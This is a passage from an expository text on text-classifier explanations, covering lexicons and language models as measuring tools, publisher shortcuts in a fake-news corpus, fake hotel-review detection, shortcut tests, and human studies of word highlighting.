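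All the models they compared classified every test sentence correctly. The explanations were almost perfectly stable and gave the name nearly all the relevance. The researchers then replaced "James" with random words, so that the classes differed only in whether "John" appeared. The models could still learn the task perfectly, but for sentences without "John", stability dropped to around 0.7 and the relevance was spread more evenly over the words. The highest values tended to be at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced name.

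A correlation of 0.7 is still fairly high, since random explanations would give about 0. The irrelevant words highlighted were partly the same across models. Training a classifier several times and keeping only the words highlighted every time is a reasonable check for unstable atoms, but it might therefore miss this problem. Someone who saw "today" highlighted in one of these sentences could not tell that the reason was the missing name.

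If contributions were measured relative to an average text, as with the absent "home" in the spam filter, a list could show "John (absent)". Nearly every word in a large dictionary is absent from any given text, so the list would have to include only words whose absence changes the score noticeably. These are words that are both common and heavily weighted.

### Lexicons and language models as measuring instruments

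Language models can take account of context, so researchers increasingly use them for the work that lexicons used to do. Bisharat and Hean (2026), in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, compared the two on 2,264 sentences from financial news that experts had unanimously classified as positive, neutral or negative. About 61% were neutral. The language models in the table are small, and the researchers gave them instructions but no training for the task:

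| Method | Accuracy | F1 for negative sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "neutral" | about 61% | 0% |
| VADER | 57.1% | 27.8% |
| Loughran and McDonald's lists | 64.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters) | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 88.7% | 92.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) | 92.1% | 91.5% |

The finance lists barely beat a program that ignores the text, and VADER does worse than that program. But single sentences are a hard test for a word list. Words on Loughran and McDonald's positive and negative lists make up about 2.1% of the words in the annual reports. At that rate, a 25-word sentence would contain about 0.5 listed words on average, so many sentences would contain none.

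Better classification also didn't make the scores more useful for economics. Bisharat and Hean applied the same methods to 221 earnings announcements from 15 large companies. Several methods gave scores that were related to how far earnings differed from analysts' forecasts, but none was significantly related to the next day's share return. The more accurate methods didn't produce stronger relationships.

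Part of the gap between lexicons and language models comes from words the lexicons don't list, rather than from context. Lin and Morency trained linear classifiers on 52 LIWC categories to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy was 67.8% with plain word counts. It rose to 78.7% when the counts included words with embeddings similar to those of listed words, and to 86.5% when a language model compared whole sentences with each category. More than half of the improvement came from recognising more words. The rest may be due to context or to a newer embedding model.

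*When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026) makes a stronger case against lexicons, using 32,625 sentences from interviews with four commentators on economics and world affairs. In the interviews with the investor Ray Dalio, monthly counts of negative words and certainty words correlated at 0.851. When a language model classified the sentences instead, the correlation was 0.206. Chen concludes that the apparent link between pessimism and certainty came from counting words without their context.

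This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of context. As printed, Chen's formula multiplies the rate at which words occur in a month by the number of interviews in that month. Even if all interviews contained the same words, a month with five interviews would get five times the count of a month with one, for both kinds of words, and the two counts would correlate perfectly. The language model's figures are shares of sentences, so they don't have this problem. The formula may also explain why words of doubt correlated with negative words (0.868) as strongly as words of certainty did.

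Chen's check of individual sentences is better evidence. The lexicon marked 547 of Dalio's sentences as certain, but the language model classified 223 of them (40.8%) differently, 135 as hedged and 88 as neutral. In one, Dalio says he is "relatively confident of some things, but never absolutely totally confident", and the lexicon counts "never" and "absolutely" as signs of certainty. In another, the "certain" in "a certain body" means "particular". The 40.8% is a rate of disagreement and not necessarily the lexicon's error rate, because no human annotators checked the classifications and the language model had instructions to choose "neutral" when unsure.

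A classifier trained on single words can still outperform language models that are given no examples. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025) compared the two on 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half of them fake. A linear classifier on single words had an F1 of 0.88, while four language models without examples scored between 0.30 and 0.59. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on reviews from the same collection, and some of its words, including "Chicago", may not be useful for other cities.

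### The remaining case for lexicons

*Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (2026) describes lexicons as transparent and computationally efficient, and warns that a language model's output can depend on the prompt and the model version. A published word list always gives the same count for the same text. Using a published list also limits researchers' freedom to choose words that produce the result they want, which Loughran and McDonald mention as an advantage of the Harvard list.

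Researchers have to test a language model for this kind of consistency. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) proposes measuring how well a model's annotations agree when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) argues that model annotations need the same reliability checks as human ones. Lexicons have less of an advantage than they used to, because researchers can store an open model, document the prompt and rerun both later, as Bisharat and Hean point out.

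Repeatability doesn't make a measurement valid, either. LIWC would count the reboot messages as angry every time. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* also warns that even a small average error can distort a statistical result if the error is related to another variable in the analysis. The warning is about language models, but the pager study had the same problem with a lexicon, because false hits became more common as the day went on.

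Lexicons may be more useful for describing texts than for classifying them. *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (2026) found that LIWC added little stable predictive value in tasks related to depression, but described its categories as useful for showing how language varies between collections. To describe texts this way, a researcher can list every word that contributed to a count and read the passages containing that word. Pury found the reboot messages using a spreadsheet's search function.

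## Atoms that identify the source of a text instead of the concept

Adding phrases such as "no problems" to a dictionary makes clear why "problems" can be evidence of a satisfied customer. Phrases don't help when an atom predicts the class only because it indicates where a text came from, as "lor" may do in the text-message data. The classifier uses such an atom, and the atom's name can be accurate, but the atom tracks the source of the text instead of the class the developer had in mind. The clearest example is "Fake and Real News", a collection of articles that researchers often use to build fake-news detectors.

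### Capital letters in headlines

Wan and colleagues' compression-based dictionary beat all nine rival methods on only one of six datasets, a collection of real and false news, where its accuracy was 98.92%. Its top atoms for real news included "to", "in", "for", "say" and "on". Those for false news included "The", "To", "IN", "VIDEO" and "Video".

None of these words has much to do with truth, and "to" and "To" are the same word. The difference is probably one of headline style. All the real articles come from the news agency Reuters, which capitalises only the first word and names in its headlines. Many websites capitalise almost every word and put some words entirely in capitals. Here are two invented headlines about the same vote:

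- Lawmakers to vote on budget in March, aides say
- VIDEO: The Lawmakers Are Set To Vote On Budget IN MARCH

The first headline contains "to", "on", "in" and "say", while the second contains "VIDEO", "The", "To" and "IN". A classifier with these atoms would probably call the first real and the second false, whether or not the vote takes place.

Wan and colleagues describe the texts in this dataset as no more than 20 words long. The full articles average about 400 words, so the study probably used only the headlines. Wan and colleagues cite the difference between "in" and "IN" as an example of the method's "nuanced sensitivity to contextual variations", but this difference seems to reflect a publisher's capitalization rules.

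### What a near-perfect score measures

Many classifiers score above 98% on this corpus, although judging whether an article is true usually requires evidence from outside the text. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited the corpus to find out why. The corpus combines 21,417 Reuters articles with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged, so an article's publisher determines its class.

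Verma began with a classifier whose only input was the article's subject field, and it reached an F1 of 1.000. The field identifies the class because every real article has the subject "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and every false one has one of six other subjects.

The text contains similar giveaways. The agency's name appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the false ones. A classifier with "Reuters" as its only atom would be right about 99.6% of the time. The corpus also contains many duplicates, and 19.4% of the articles in an ordinary test set also occur word for word in the training set. Verma removed both kinds of giveaway and trained a linear classifier on words and two-word phrases:

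| Input to the classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.000 |
| Headline and article, uncleaned | 0.994 |
| Agency name removed | 0.989 |
| Duplicates removed | 0.987 |
| Agency name and duplicates removed | 0.981 |

The cleaning barely made a difference. Afterward, the strongest words for real news included "said", weekday names and "factbox", a Reuters heading for background summaries. The strongest words for false news included "video", "featured", "image", "getty" and "watch".

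In this list, the attributions and weekdays reflect Reuters house style, and "featured image" and "Getty Images" come from picture credits on websites. A website would print the same credit under an accurate article. A reader could easily mistake these words for evidence that real journalism quotes people and gives dates, while false news depends on exciting pictures.

### Why deleting the words doesn't help

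An obvious remedy is to delete the suspicious words and train the classifier again. Verma ranked all single words by the size of their weights and removed more and more of them, together with any phrase that contained them:

| Words deleted | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.981 |
| 10 | 0.976 |
| 50 | 0.966 |
| 100 | 0.960 |
| 500 | 0.938 |
| 1,000 | 0.926 |

Even without its 1,000 strongest words, the classifier scores far higher than the roughly 0.63 that a program would get by calling every article false.

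Many weak signs of a publisher's style can together identify the publisher almost perfectly. Suppose 200 words each appear in 60% of real articles and 40% of false ones, independently of each other. A classifier that used only one of these words would be right 60% of the time, but a vote among all 200 would be right about 99.8% of the time. If someone deleted half of the words, a vote among the other 100 would still be right about 98% of the time. In practice, words aren't independent, so the votes would be less accurate than this.

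Deletion also requires people to recognise which words are suspicious. They would probably notice "getty", but "said" and "Wednesday" look harmless. Nothing in the training data would push the classifier towards a better rule. The corpus has no false articles from Reuters, and any true article from a flagged website is still labelled false. A rule that recognises publishers would therefore score as well as one that recognises falsehoods, and it is much easier to learn. With only 543 training articles, Verma's classifier already reached an F1 of 0.933.

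Researchers can easily overestimate what cleaning has achieved. In *FakeSwarm*, Wu and Ye (2023) noticed that articles beginning with the Reuters tag were always real, so they removed the tag to make the same corpus "as objective and unbiased as possible". Their system still scored over 97%, which they took as evidence for their method. They also state that the subject field can't help distinguish real from false news, although the subjects they list for the two classes don't overlap.

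### New topics and a new corpus

Verma next tested the classifiers on unfamiliar topics. They were trained on Reuters' political news and three of the false-news subjects, and tested on Reuters' world news and the remaining three. Verma compared the best linear classifier with DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model that can take account of word order and context:

| Measure | Linear, random split | Linear, new topics | DistilBERT, random split | DistilBERT, new topics |
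|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.991 | 0.807 | 0.999 | 0.259 |
| F1 with the original class proportions | 0.991 | 0.943 | 0.999 | 0.689 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.948 | 1.000 | 0.871 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.9995 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.965 |

The first row makes the drop in performance look larger than it is. Only 11.9% of the articles on the new topics were false, compared with 46.1% in the random split, so the same rate of false alarms lowers F1 much more. The second row corrects for this by testing on samples with the original proportions. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the proportions either. Average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, also tends to fall when false articles become rarer, but Verma treats it as unaffected and bases the main comparison on it.

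DistilBERT, the more powerful model, did worse on the new topics by every measure, although it had done better on the random split. Its precision and recall imply that it classified about 77% of the Reuters world news articles as false. Its F1 on validation data from the training topics was 0.9995, so a developer would have had no warning of this failure. The result was similar in all five training runs.

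Verma concludes that DistilBERT learned the publishers' style more sharply than the linear model did. But all the real articles in this test came from Reuters, so a model that had learned to recognise Reuters in general should have done well. DistilBERT more likely learned features specific to Reuters' political coverage. The linear model's good results on the new topics are also ambiguous, since it could have achieved them just by recognising the publisher. A test on later articles has the same weakness. Both models did almost as well on those as on a random split, presumably because the publishers and their habits had stayed the same.

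Testing on LIAR removes the link to these publishers. LIAR is a separate collection of short political statements rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Verma trained the models on the whole news corpus and tested them on 1,267 LIAR statements. ROC-AUC fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, and every model was less accurate than a program that called every statement true.

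The models evidently hadn't learned a general way to recognise falsehoods. The test doesn't show what they learned instead, because LIAR differs from the news corpus in more than its source. LIAR's statements are single claims averaging 18 words, and Verma acknowledges that the change from articles could explain part of the drop.

### Changing the facts but not the style

A more direct test keeps the source the same and changes only whether the text is true. In *SoK*, a review of research on detecting misinformation, Xiao and Mayer (2023) ran this test on a published neural network that was 99.5% accurate on the "Fake and Real News" corpus. They collected 100 articles each from Reuters and the *New York Times*, then made half of each set false by changing names, negating verbs and altering statistics, which left the house style unchanged.

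The network was right about half the time on both mixed sets, no better than guessing. It classified 71% of the unaltered *New York Times* articles and 74% of the altered ones as real, so changing the facts made hardly any difference to its classifications.

The Reuters results are harder to interpret. Xiao and Mayer report that the network rejected every untouched Reuters article in the mixed set, but also that it was 72.7% accurate on the original 100 Reuters articles, so it rejected only about 27 of them. If the 50 untouched articles came from those 100, at least one of the figures must be wrong. Rejecting Reuters articles would also be strange for a network that had learned to associate Reuters' style with real news. The experiment is good evidence that the network doesn't check facts, but weaker evidence about which features of style it uses.

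A classifier that reads only the text is unlikely to pass this test, because changing "12%" to "21%" usually leaves no other sign in the wording. A developer could honestly say that the network detects certain publishers' writing, but not that it detects false statements.

### Why "Chicago" predicts fake hotel reviews

In other cases, the puzzling word may reflect something that does belong to the class. In Qu and colleagues' single-word classifiers for Chicago hotel reviews, "Chicago" was one of the strongest indicators of deception. Verified travellers wrote the genuine reviews, and crowd workers wrote the deceptive ones.

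To find reliably predictive words, the researchers split the reviews into ten parts and trained ten classifiers, leaving out a different part each time. They listed the 25 strongest words for each class from each classifier and kept only those that appeared in all ten lists for a class. This left 16 words for genuine reviews, including "river", "bathroom" and "priceline", and 14 for deceptive ones, including "Chicago", "luxury" and "husband".

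The procedure excludes words that depend on a few unusual reviews, although any two of the training sets share eight ninths of their texts. It can't exclude shortcuts, because if the crowd workers had a habit that travellers don't, its traces would be equally strong in all ten parts.

Qu and colleagues then gave the 30 words to four language models, asked what patterns the words might reflect, and combined the answers into nine conjectures. One was that deceptive reviews often use "prominent place or brand names", which would explain "Chicago". Another was that genuine reviews mention specific features of the room.

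As a test of the nine conjectures, the same models classified the reviews with and without them in the prompt. Adding the conjectures raised accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points and F1 by 5 to 11 points, but every model still scored far below the word classifier. The words behind the conjectures came from these same reviews, so this wasn't a test on new data.

Perhaps any list of warning signs would make a model more suspicious and so catch more fakes. The researchers checked this with one of the models, Haiku 4.5, by giving it conjectures from other sources:

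| Source of the conjectures in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No conjectures | 66.9% |
| The model's prior knowledge | 59.9% |
| 60 sample reviews | 62.7% |
| The 30 predictive words | 69.6% |

Only the conjectures based on the predictive words helped, so their content evidently matters.

The researchers also tested whether the patterns hold in other cities by training linear classifiers on the Chicago reviews and applying them to 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles, half of them deceptive. For each conjecture, they scored a review by how likely a language model would be to produce it if told to write a review that fits the conjecture.

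| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 74.0% | 0.696 |
| Nine conjectures | 71.7% | 0.752 |
| Single words and conjectures | 77.9% | 0.751 |

Adding the conjectures improved both scores, but the conjectures may not be the reason. The probability of a whole review is the product of the probabilities of its words, so it depends heavily on the review's length and how predictable its wording is, whatever the prompt. The classifier could have used those properties instead. Repeating the test with nine irrelevant prompts would show how much of the improvement remains without the conjectures.

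More direct evidence for the place-name conjecture comes from a classifier trained on the reviews from the other three cities. The names of those cities were among its strongest signs of deception. The atom "names the city" would therefore still be useful for those reviews, although "Chicago" would not.

Finally, Qu and colleagues studied whether the conjectures help people. In an online study with 220 participants, those who had seen the conjectures were significantly better at spotting deceptive reviews on their own than those who had seen only the predictive words. In a lab study, eight people judged reviews alongside a classifier's prediction. In one phase, they saw only the predictive words highlighted, and in the other, they also saw the matching conjectures. All eight found the words alone confusing and often made up their own explanations. Most accepted some conjectures and rejected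 others, depending on whether the conjectures matched their own ideas about fake reviews.

### Does better prediction confirm the explanation?

A conjecture can be true of deceptive reviews without being the reason the classifier uses the word. The researchers tested all nine conjectures together, so the improvement could have come from the conjecture about rooms, for example, even if the one about place names were wrong. They acknowledge that their tests don't guarantee a faithful explanation of the classifier.

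The word classifier also cannot recognise when a place name is used for emphasis. A traveller who writes "we walked along the Chicago River" activates the atom "Chicago", and so does a crowd worker who repeats the hotel's full name. At best, the conjecture explains why the word is more common in the deceptive reviews, and training gave it that weight because of this difference in frequency.

Another possible explanation is that crowd workers repeated the city's name from their instructions. They wrote the deceptive reviews for all four cities, and the instructions may have named the hotel and its city. If so, "names the city" would be a sign of a writing assignment, and it might not help detect fake reviews by hotel owners or their competitors. Transfer to Houston doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because crowd workers wrote the deceptive reviews for Houston too.

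Two further tests could check this conjecture. Researchers could count how often "Chicago" appears inside a hotel's name and how often it appears elsewhere. If the conjecture is right, hotel names should account for most of the difference between the classes. Researchers could also ask crowd workers to write honest reviews of hotels where they had stayed. If "Chicago" were as common in those reviews as in the deceptive ones, the word would indicate that a crowd worker wrote the review, not that the review is deceptive.

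### How to test for a shortcut

The easiest test is to train a classifier only on metadata, such as the subject, date or website. A high score means that the source nearly determines the class, so accuracy on the text is weak evidence of what the classifier has learned. For the hotel reviews, a classifier trained only on a field recording who wrote each review would score 100%.

If there are no such fields, developers can train a classifier to predict the source from the atoms. Fomin did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) for classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models. The training data combined 18 datasets, many of which contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. A classifier using the atoms of a sparse autoencoder identified the correct dataset 96.6% of the time. This shows that the atoms contain information about the source, but not that the malicious-prompt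 classifier relies on it.

A simple word classifier is also worth training, even if the final system will be more complex. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) found that one scored about 78% using only the headlines of a celebrity-heavy news dataset, close to the 81% of a language model that read the whole articles. The word classifier's strongest words for unreliable news included "brad", "pitt" and "jenner". When a simple classifier relies on words with no clear link to reliability and still scores nearly as well as a more complex model, this suggests that the dataset is biased.

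A deletion curve like Verma's then shows whether the problem is limited to a few words. If accuracy collapses after ten deletions, someone can examine those ten words, but if it declines slowly, cleaning the text is unlikely to work. A slow decline doesn't prove that the classifier relies on a shortcut, though, because a concept that people express in many words would produce the same curve.

The most informative tests change the relationship between source and class. When each class has several sources, developers can reserve some sources for testing. Zhou and colleagues did this with a collection that labels each article with its website's reliability rating. A language model's accuracy fell from 96.9% on a random split to an average of 80.4% on unfamiliar websites, where guessing would score 50%. The results varied widely between splits, so testing on a single held-out group of websites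 isn't enough. This test is impossible with "Fake and Real News" because all its real articles come from one agency.

Fomin used a similar test to examine individual atoms, leaving out one dataset at a time and comparing each atom's weight with its usual value:

retention = smallest weight with one dataset left out / weight with all datasets

Suppose an atom's weight is normally 2.0 but falls to 0.1 when one dataset is missing. Its retention, the ratio of the second weight to the first, is 0.05, which suggests that the atom was useful mainly for that dataset. With a retention cut-off of 0.5, 28% of the 50 atoms with the largest weights were classified as shortcuts in one language model and 44% in another. For the first model, the figure ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the cut-off. Some of these atoms may not be shortcuts, because a weight can also fall when training shifts it to a correlated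 atom.

When Fomin set the 14 shortcut atoms of the first model to zero, AUC changed by only 0.1 percentage points. Other atoms evidently made up for them, as the remaining words did in Verma's deletion test. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these atoms caused the classifier's poor results on unfamiliar datasets.

Collecting texts without the usual link between source and class is better still. For news, Verma suggests comparing a publisher's retracted or corrected articles with its other articles. For the text-message filter, the equivalent would be spam from Singapore and ordinary messages from Britain. If "lor" still counted against spam after training on those messages as well, the sender's location would no longer be a likely explanation.

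## What people conclude from a list of influential words

Tests for shortcuts are meant for developers, but a customer whose review a website has rejected sees at most a few words, perhaps highlighted in the text. Even if the classifier used exactly these words, the customer still has to work out how it would treat a different review.

Researchers measure this with *forward simulation*, in which people predict a classifier's output on new cases. A prediction is correct if it matches the classifier's output, even if that output is wrong. Barez and colleagues define utility as the difference in people's accuracy with and without explanations.

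If a test shows a new message with "claim" highlighted in the colour for spam, people can tell the answer from the colour. Many studies therefore show explanations only during practice.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) also tested *counterfactual simulation*, in which people see a text, the classifier's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of the text. This test would expose a reader's mistaken belief that the prize message would get past the spam filter without the word "free". Across five explanation methods and more than 2,100 responses, LIME helped people predict the output of a classifier of tabular data, but no method clearly helped with text. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), people predicted a film-review classifier's output correctly 68% of the time after practising with LIME explanations, and 75% of the time after practising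 with random ones. The difference is probably noise, but the results provide no evidence that the LIME explanations helped.

### How correct an explanation has to be

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, directly varied how correct the explanations were. They used curves instead of text so that their 200 participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Each curve contained an extra peak (class A) or an extra valley (class B), hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heatmap marked the part of the curve that had supposedly determined an AI's decision, without showing whether it was a peak or a valley.

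For some participants, the researchers shifted the heatmap so that it only partly covered the right place. Everyone made 20 practice predictions with feedback and then 20 test predictions without it. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap with the right place | Participants | Mean accuracy | Described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
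| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct, and it differed little between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with an estimated loss of 6.6 points and a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The result therefore doesn't show that an 85% correct explanation is good enough. Given how much the scores varied, a study would need about 125 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real loss of 6.6 points.

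Of the 51 participants who saw fully correct explanations, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test cases right, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of these 23 described the right rule. Nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Someone guessing would get 16 or more right only about 0.6% of the time, so the nine were probably not lucky. They may have struggled to put what they had learned into words, or used a rule that usually gives the same answer as the real one. A reader who thinks the spam filter detects fraudulent prizes is using a rule of this kind.

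Participants' sense of understanding was a poor indicator of how well they could predict. At 70% overlap, 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and at 55% overlap, 37% did, although both groups predicted barely better than chance.

Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation is better than none. The results also may not carry over to text, because words already mean something to readers. But word highlighting has the same limitation as the heatmap. It can show that "free" mattered without showing whether the classifier distinguishes a free ringtone from a friend who is free tonight.

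### Exact weights for fake hotel reviews

The study whose classifier most resembles a dictionary-based one is *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021). It had 173 participants, about 25 per group. One of its classifiers was a linear model on single words that distinguished genuine from fake hotel reviews with 87.8% accuracy. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, so participants had little prior knowledge to rely on.

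During practice, one group saw words highlighted according to the classifier's actual weights, and a control group saw no highlighting. Both could edit the reviews and watch the prediction change. The first group predicted the classifier's output correctly 54.5% of the time and the control group 53.1%. Adjusted for differences between sets of reviews, the estimated benefit of highlighting was 2.3 percentage points, with an interval from −2.1 to 6.7. With groups this small, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

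Participants also tried to edit reviews to make the classifier less confident. On test reviews without highlighting, those who had practised with the weights lowered its confidence by 8.9 points on average, compared with 5.9 for the control group. The evidence for this difference is borderline, since the paper's text reports a p-value below 0.05 but its table reports only p < 0.1.

The results were clearer with the language model BERT. Arora and colleagues trained a linear classifier to imitate it, then showed participants that classifier's 20 strongest words for each class, along with highlighting in the practice reviews. In the test, these participants changed BERT's answer for 31.6% of reviews, compared with 12.4% for the control group. But they were no better than the control group at predicting its answers (55.7% against 57.1%).

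Changing a classifier's prediction and anticipating it require different knowledge. Knowing a few words that push the prediction one way can be enough to change it. To anticipate it, a person has to weigh all the words in the review against each other, including many that aren't on the list. A list of influential words may therefore be more useful to someone trying to get past a filter than to someone who wants to know what the filter will do.

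### Misreading the highlighting

People can also misread highlighting that shows how important each word was to a classifier. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 English review sentences each, with words shaded a darker red the more they had mattered to a sentiment classifier. Participants rated the importance of one word per sentence to the classifier, from 1 to 7.

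The researchers assigned the shades at random, so only the shade should have affected the ratings. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, and were higher for words in shorter sentences. People also rated strongly positive and negative words higher, so they were probably mixing in their own view of what should matter. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they didn't see why a full stop would be important.

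Two further studies tested 25 German speakers, again with random shades, and 60 English speakers, with scores from a real attribution method. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies, while a word's position in the sentence affected them only in the German study. People still mostly read the colours correctly, since both effects were small compared with the effect of shade. In the first study, the F statistic, which compares an effect with the random variation in the ratings, was 729 for shade and about 4 for word length.

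The distortion could still affect how readers interpret the spam atoms of Wan and colleagues. They would tend to overrate "claim!" and underrate "to", which is short and has no obvious link to spam, even though "to" is the word that should make them suspicious of the dictionary.

Bar charts above the words removed the effect of word length, presumably because a longer word no longer gets a larger coloured area. They didn't remove most of the other effects.

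In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) confirmed the effect of word length in two experiments with Wikipedia sentences, one using responses from 64 people and the other from 36. They also found that the shade of one word changes how people read the next. With random shades, a dark "New" made "York" seem more important, while a dark neighbour outside the phrase made a word seem less important. With real attribution scores, neighbours still had an effect, but in a different pattern. Both experiments suggest that people partly read phrases even when the explanation scores single words.

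### What explanations could have added

When an explanation doesn't help, the explanation may be bad, or there may have been little left to gain. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, separate these possibilities by comparing three quantities:

possible gain = best accuracy with the text − best accuracy without it

remaining gain = best accuracy with the text − best accuracy using only people's unaided answers

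actual gain = people's accuracy with the explanation − their accuracy without it

"Best" here means the accuracy of an ideal reader who knows how the available information relates to the true class. An explanation wouldn't help this reader, because a program computes it from the text and the prediction. Explanations can only help people who don't already use all the information in the text.

Guo and colleagues applied this to two earlier experiments, one on deceptive hotel reviews and one on the sentiment of book and beer reviews. Participants had to give the true class, not the classifier's output, so the task wasn't forward simulation.

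| Task | Explanation | Actual gain in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews | Influential words highlighted | 10 (7 to 13) |
| Deceptive reviews | Similar reviews shown | 8 (4 to 11) |
| Deceptive reviews | Random words highlighted | 7 (3 to 10) |
| Sentiment, books | Four kinds of highlighting | 0 to 1 |
| Sentiment, beer | Four kinds of highlighting | −2 to 0 |

For deceptive reviews, people gained about 10 points out of a possible 50 or so without help. Highlighting influential words added about 10 of the remaining 40 or so. An ideal reader could have gained 20 to 25 points from the highlighted words alone, so people got less than half of the possible benefit from the highlighting.

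Surprisingly, highlighting random words produced most of the same benefit, even though it gave people no information about which words matter. The 10-point gain is therefore weak evidence that people learned something from the influential words. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully.

For sentiment, most of the explanations contained almost nothing beyond what people's own answers already covered. Guo and colleagues point out that their analysis would have predicted the lack of improvement before the study. They recommend first testing people without explanations to see how much there is to gain.

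### Explanations in the reader's own terms

If single words are hard to interpret, an alternative is to explain a decision with concepts readers already use. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews. The interviewees trusted short, plain reviews that mentioned both good and bad points, and distrusted excessive detail, contradictions and repeated urging to buy.

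The researchers wrote these cues into a prompt for ChatGPT, which classified reviews and used the cues to explain its answers. One explanation was that the reviewer had described the same product as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. Another 166 people compared these explanations with word highlighting for six reviews, on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better).

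Participants preferred the written explanations on every measure, with averages from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction. The statistical tests treat the 996 sets of ratings as independent, although each person contributed six, but the preference is strong enough to be clear even if every participant had given the same answer six times. The separate measures add less evidence than they seem to, because some correlated at up to 0.99, probably because people were expressing one overall opinion several times.

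A sample of this size is good evidence of what people like, at least for these six reviews. The study didn't test whether people could predict either classifier. The highlighting came from a different classifier, and the ChatGPT prompt wasn't meant to reproduce any classifier's internal logic. A second prompt asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation", so it isn't surprising that people found the result convincing.

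Naveed and colleagues argue that faithfulness to the model is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to make sense to people. This is reasonable for a shopper, because anyone can check whether a review contradicts itself, and a contradiction is a reason for doubt whatever the classifier did. But someone contesting a rejected review needs the actual reason, and an explanation built from readers' expectations might leave out an atom like "Chicago". Highlighting would show the word, though the eight people in Qu and colleagues' lab study found such words confusing on their own.

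### Experts exploring learned atoms

Learned atoms require even more interpretation because they have no names. SAEfarer, the tool Kerrigan and colleagues built for their news classifier, shows text snippets that activate an atom, along with the classifier's predictions and errors on the source articles. Users can, for example, rank atoms by how often the classifier mislabels science articles as business news when each atom is active.

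Five doctoral students who already knew about sparse autoencoders explored the classifier for 30 minutes each. They gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100, which counts as "good". Their main complaint was that the snippets were too short. When an atom was associated with many errors, they sometimes couldn't tell whether the classifier was wrong or the article was mislabeled. Most also wanted to see all the atoms active in a given text, which is necessary for explaining a single decision.

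By default, the tool shows an atom's strongest activations. For one atom, these were all about nuclear weapons, while the weaker ones were about international conflict in general. Another atom seemed to represent the Space Shuttle but was also weakly active on "shuttled" in a story about someone buying food.

Five people are enough to find common faults in a tool. If a problem affects a third of users, there is an 87% chance that at least one of five will run into it. But five people are too few to estimate how often users draw wrong conclusions, and the pilot didn't measure that. Because of the participants' expertise, the results are also a poor guide to how other people would do. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and add that their rankings show what correlates with the classifier's predictions, not what causes them.

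Guo and colleagues tested autoencoder atoms on a larger scale, but with a language model in place of human readers. The language model judged whether another model had been trained on toxic comments. The three most important atoms contained nearly all the information an ideal reader would need, yet even five atoms improved the language model's accuracy by only 4 points.

### When highlighting works

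Some of the evidence is positive. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reviews several earlier studies in which explanations based on single words helped people. In one, they helped participants choose which of two text classifiers would work better on new data, even though the other had higher test accuracy. Naveed and colleagues also consider highlighting effective for topics and sentiment, though they didn't test this.

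Inferring the concepts behind a decision from a list of influential words makes sense for classes with stable and familiar words. A stable word points to the same class in new texts, and readers link a familiar word to its class without being told. News topics usually have such words. Readers don't need an explanation of why "goalkeeper" indicates sports, and they would notice that something was wrong if "getty" were highlighted instead. Plain sentiment words such as "dreadful" and "fabulous" are also stable and familiar.

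Familiar, stable words don't fully capture sentiment, because classifiers also rely on less obvious words, such as "problems" and "minutes" in product reviews. Sarcasm has few words of its own. In fake reviews and false news, the predictive words may be stable within one collection, but readers don't know why they matter. A developer can check whether words are familiar by showing them to people without the classes and asking which class each belongs to. Testing the words on texts from another source would show whether they are stable.

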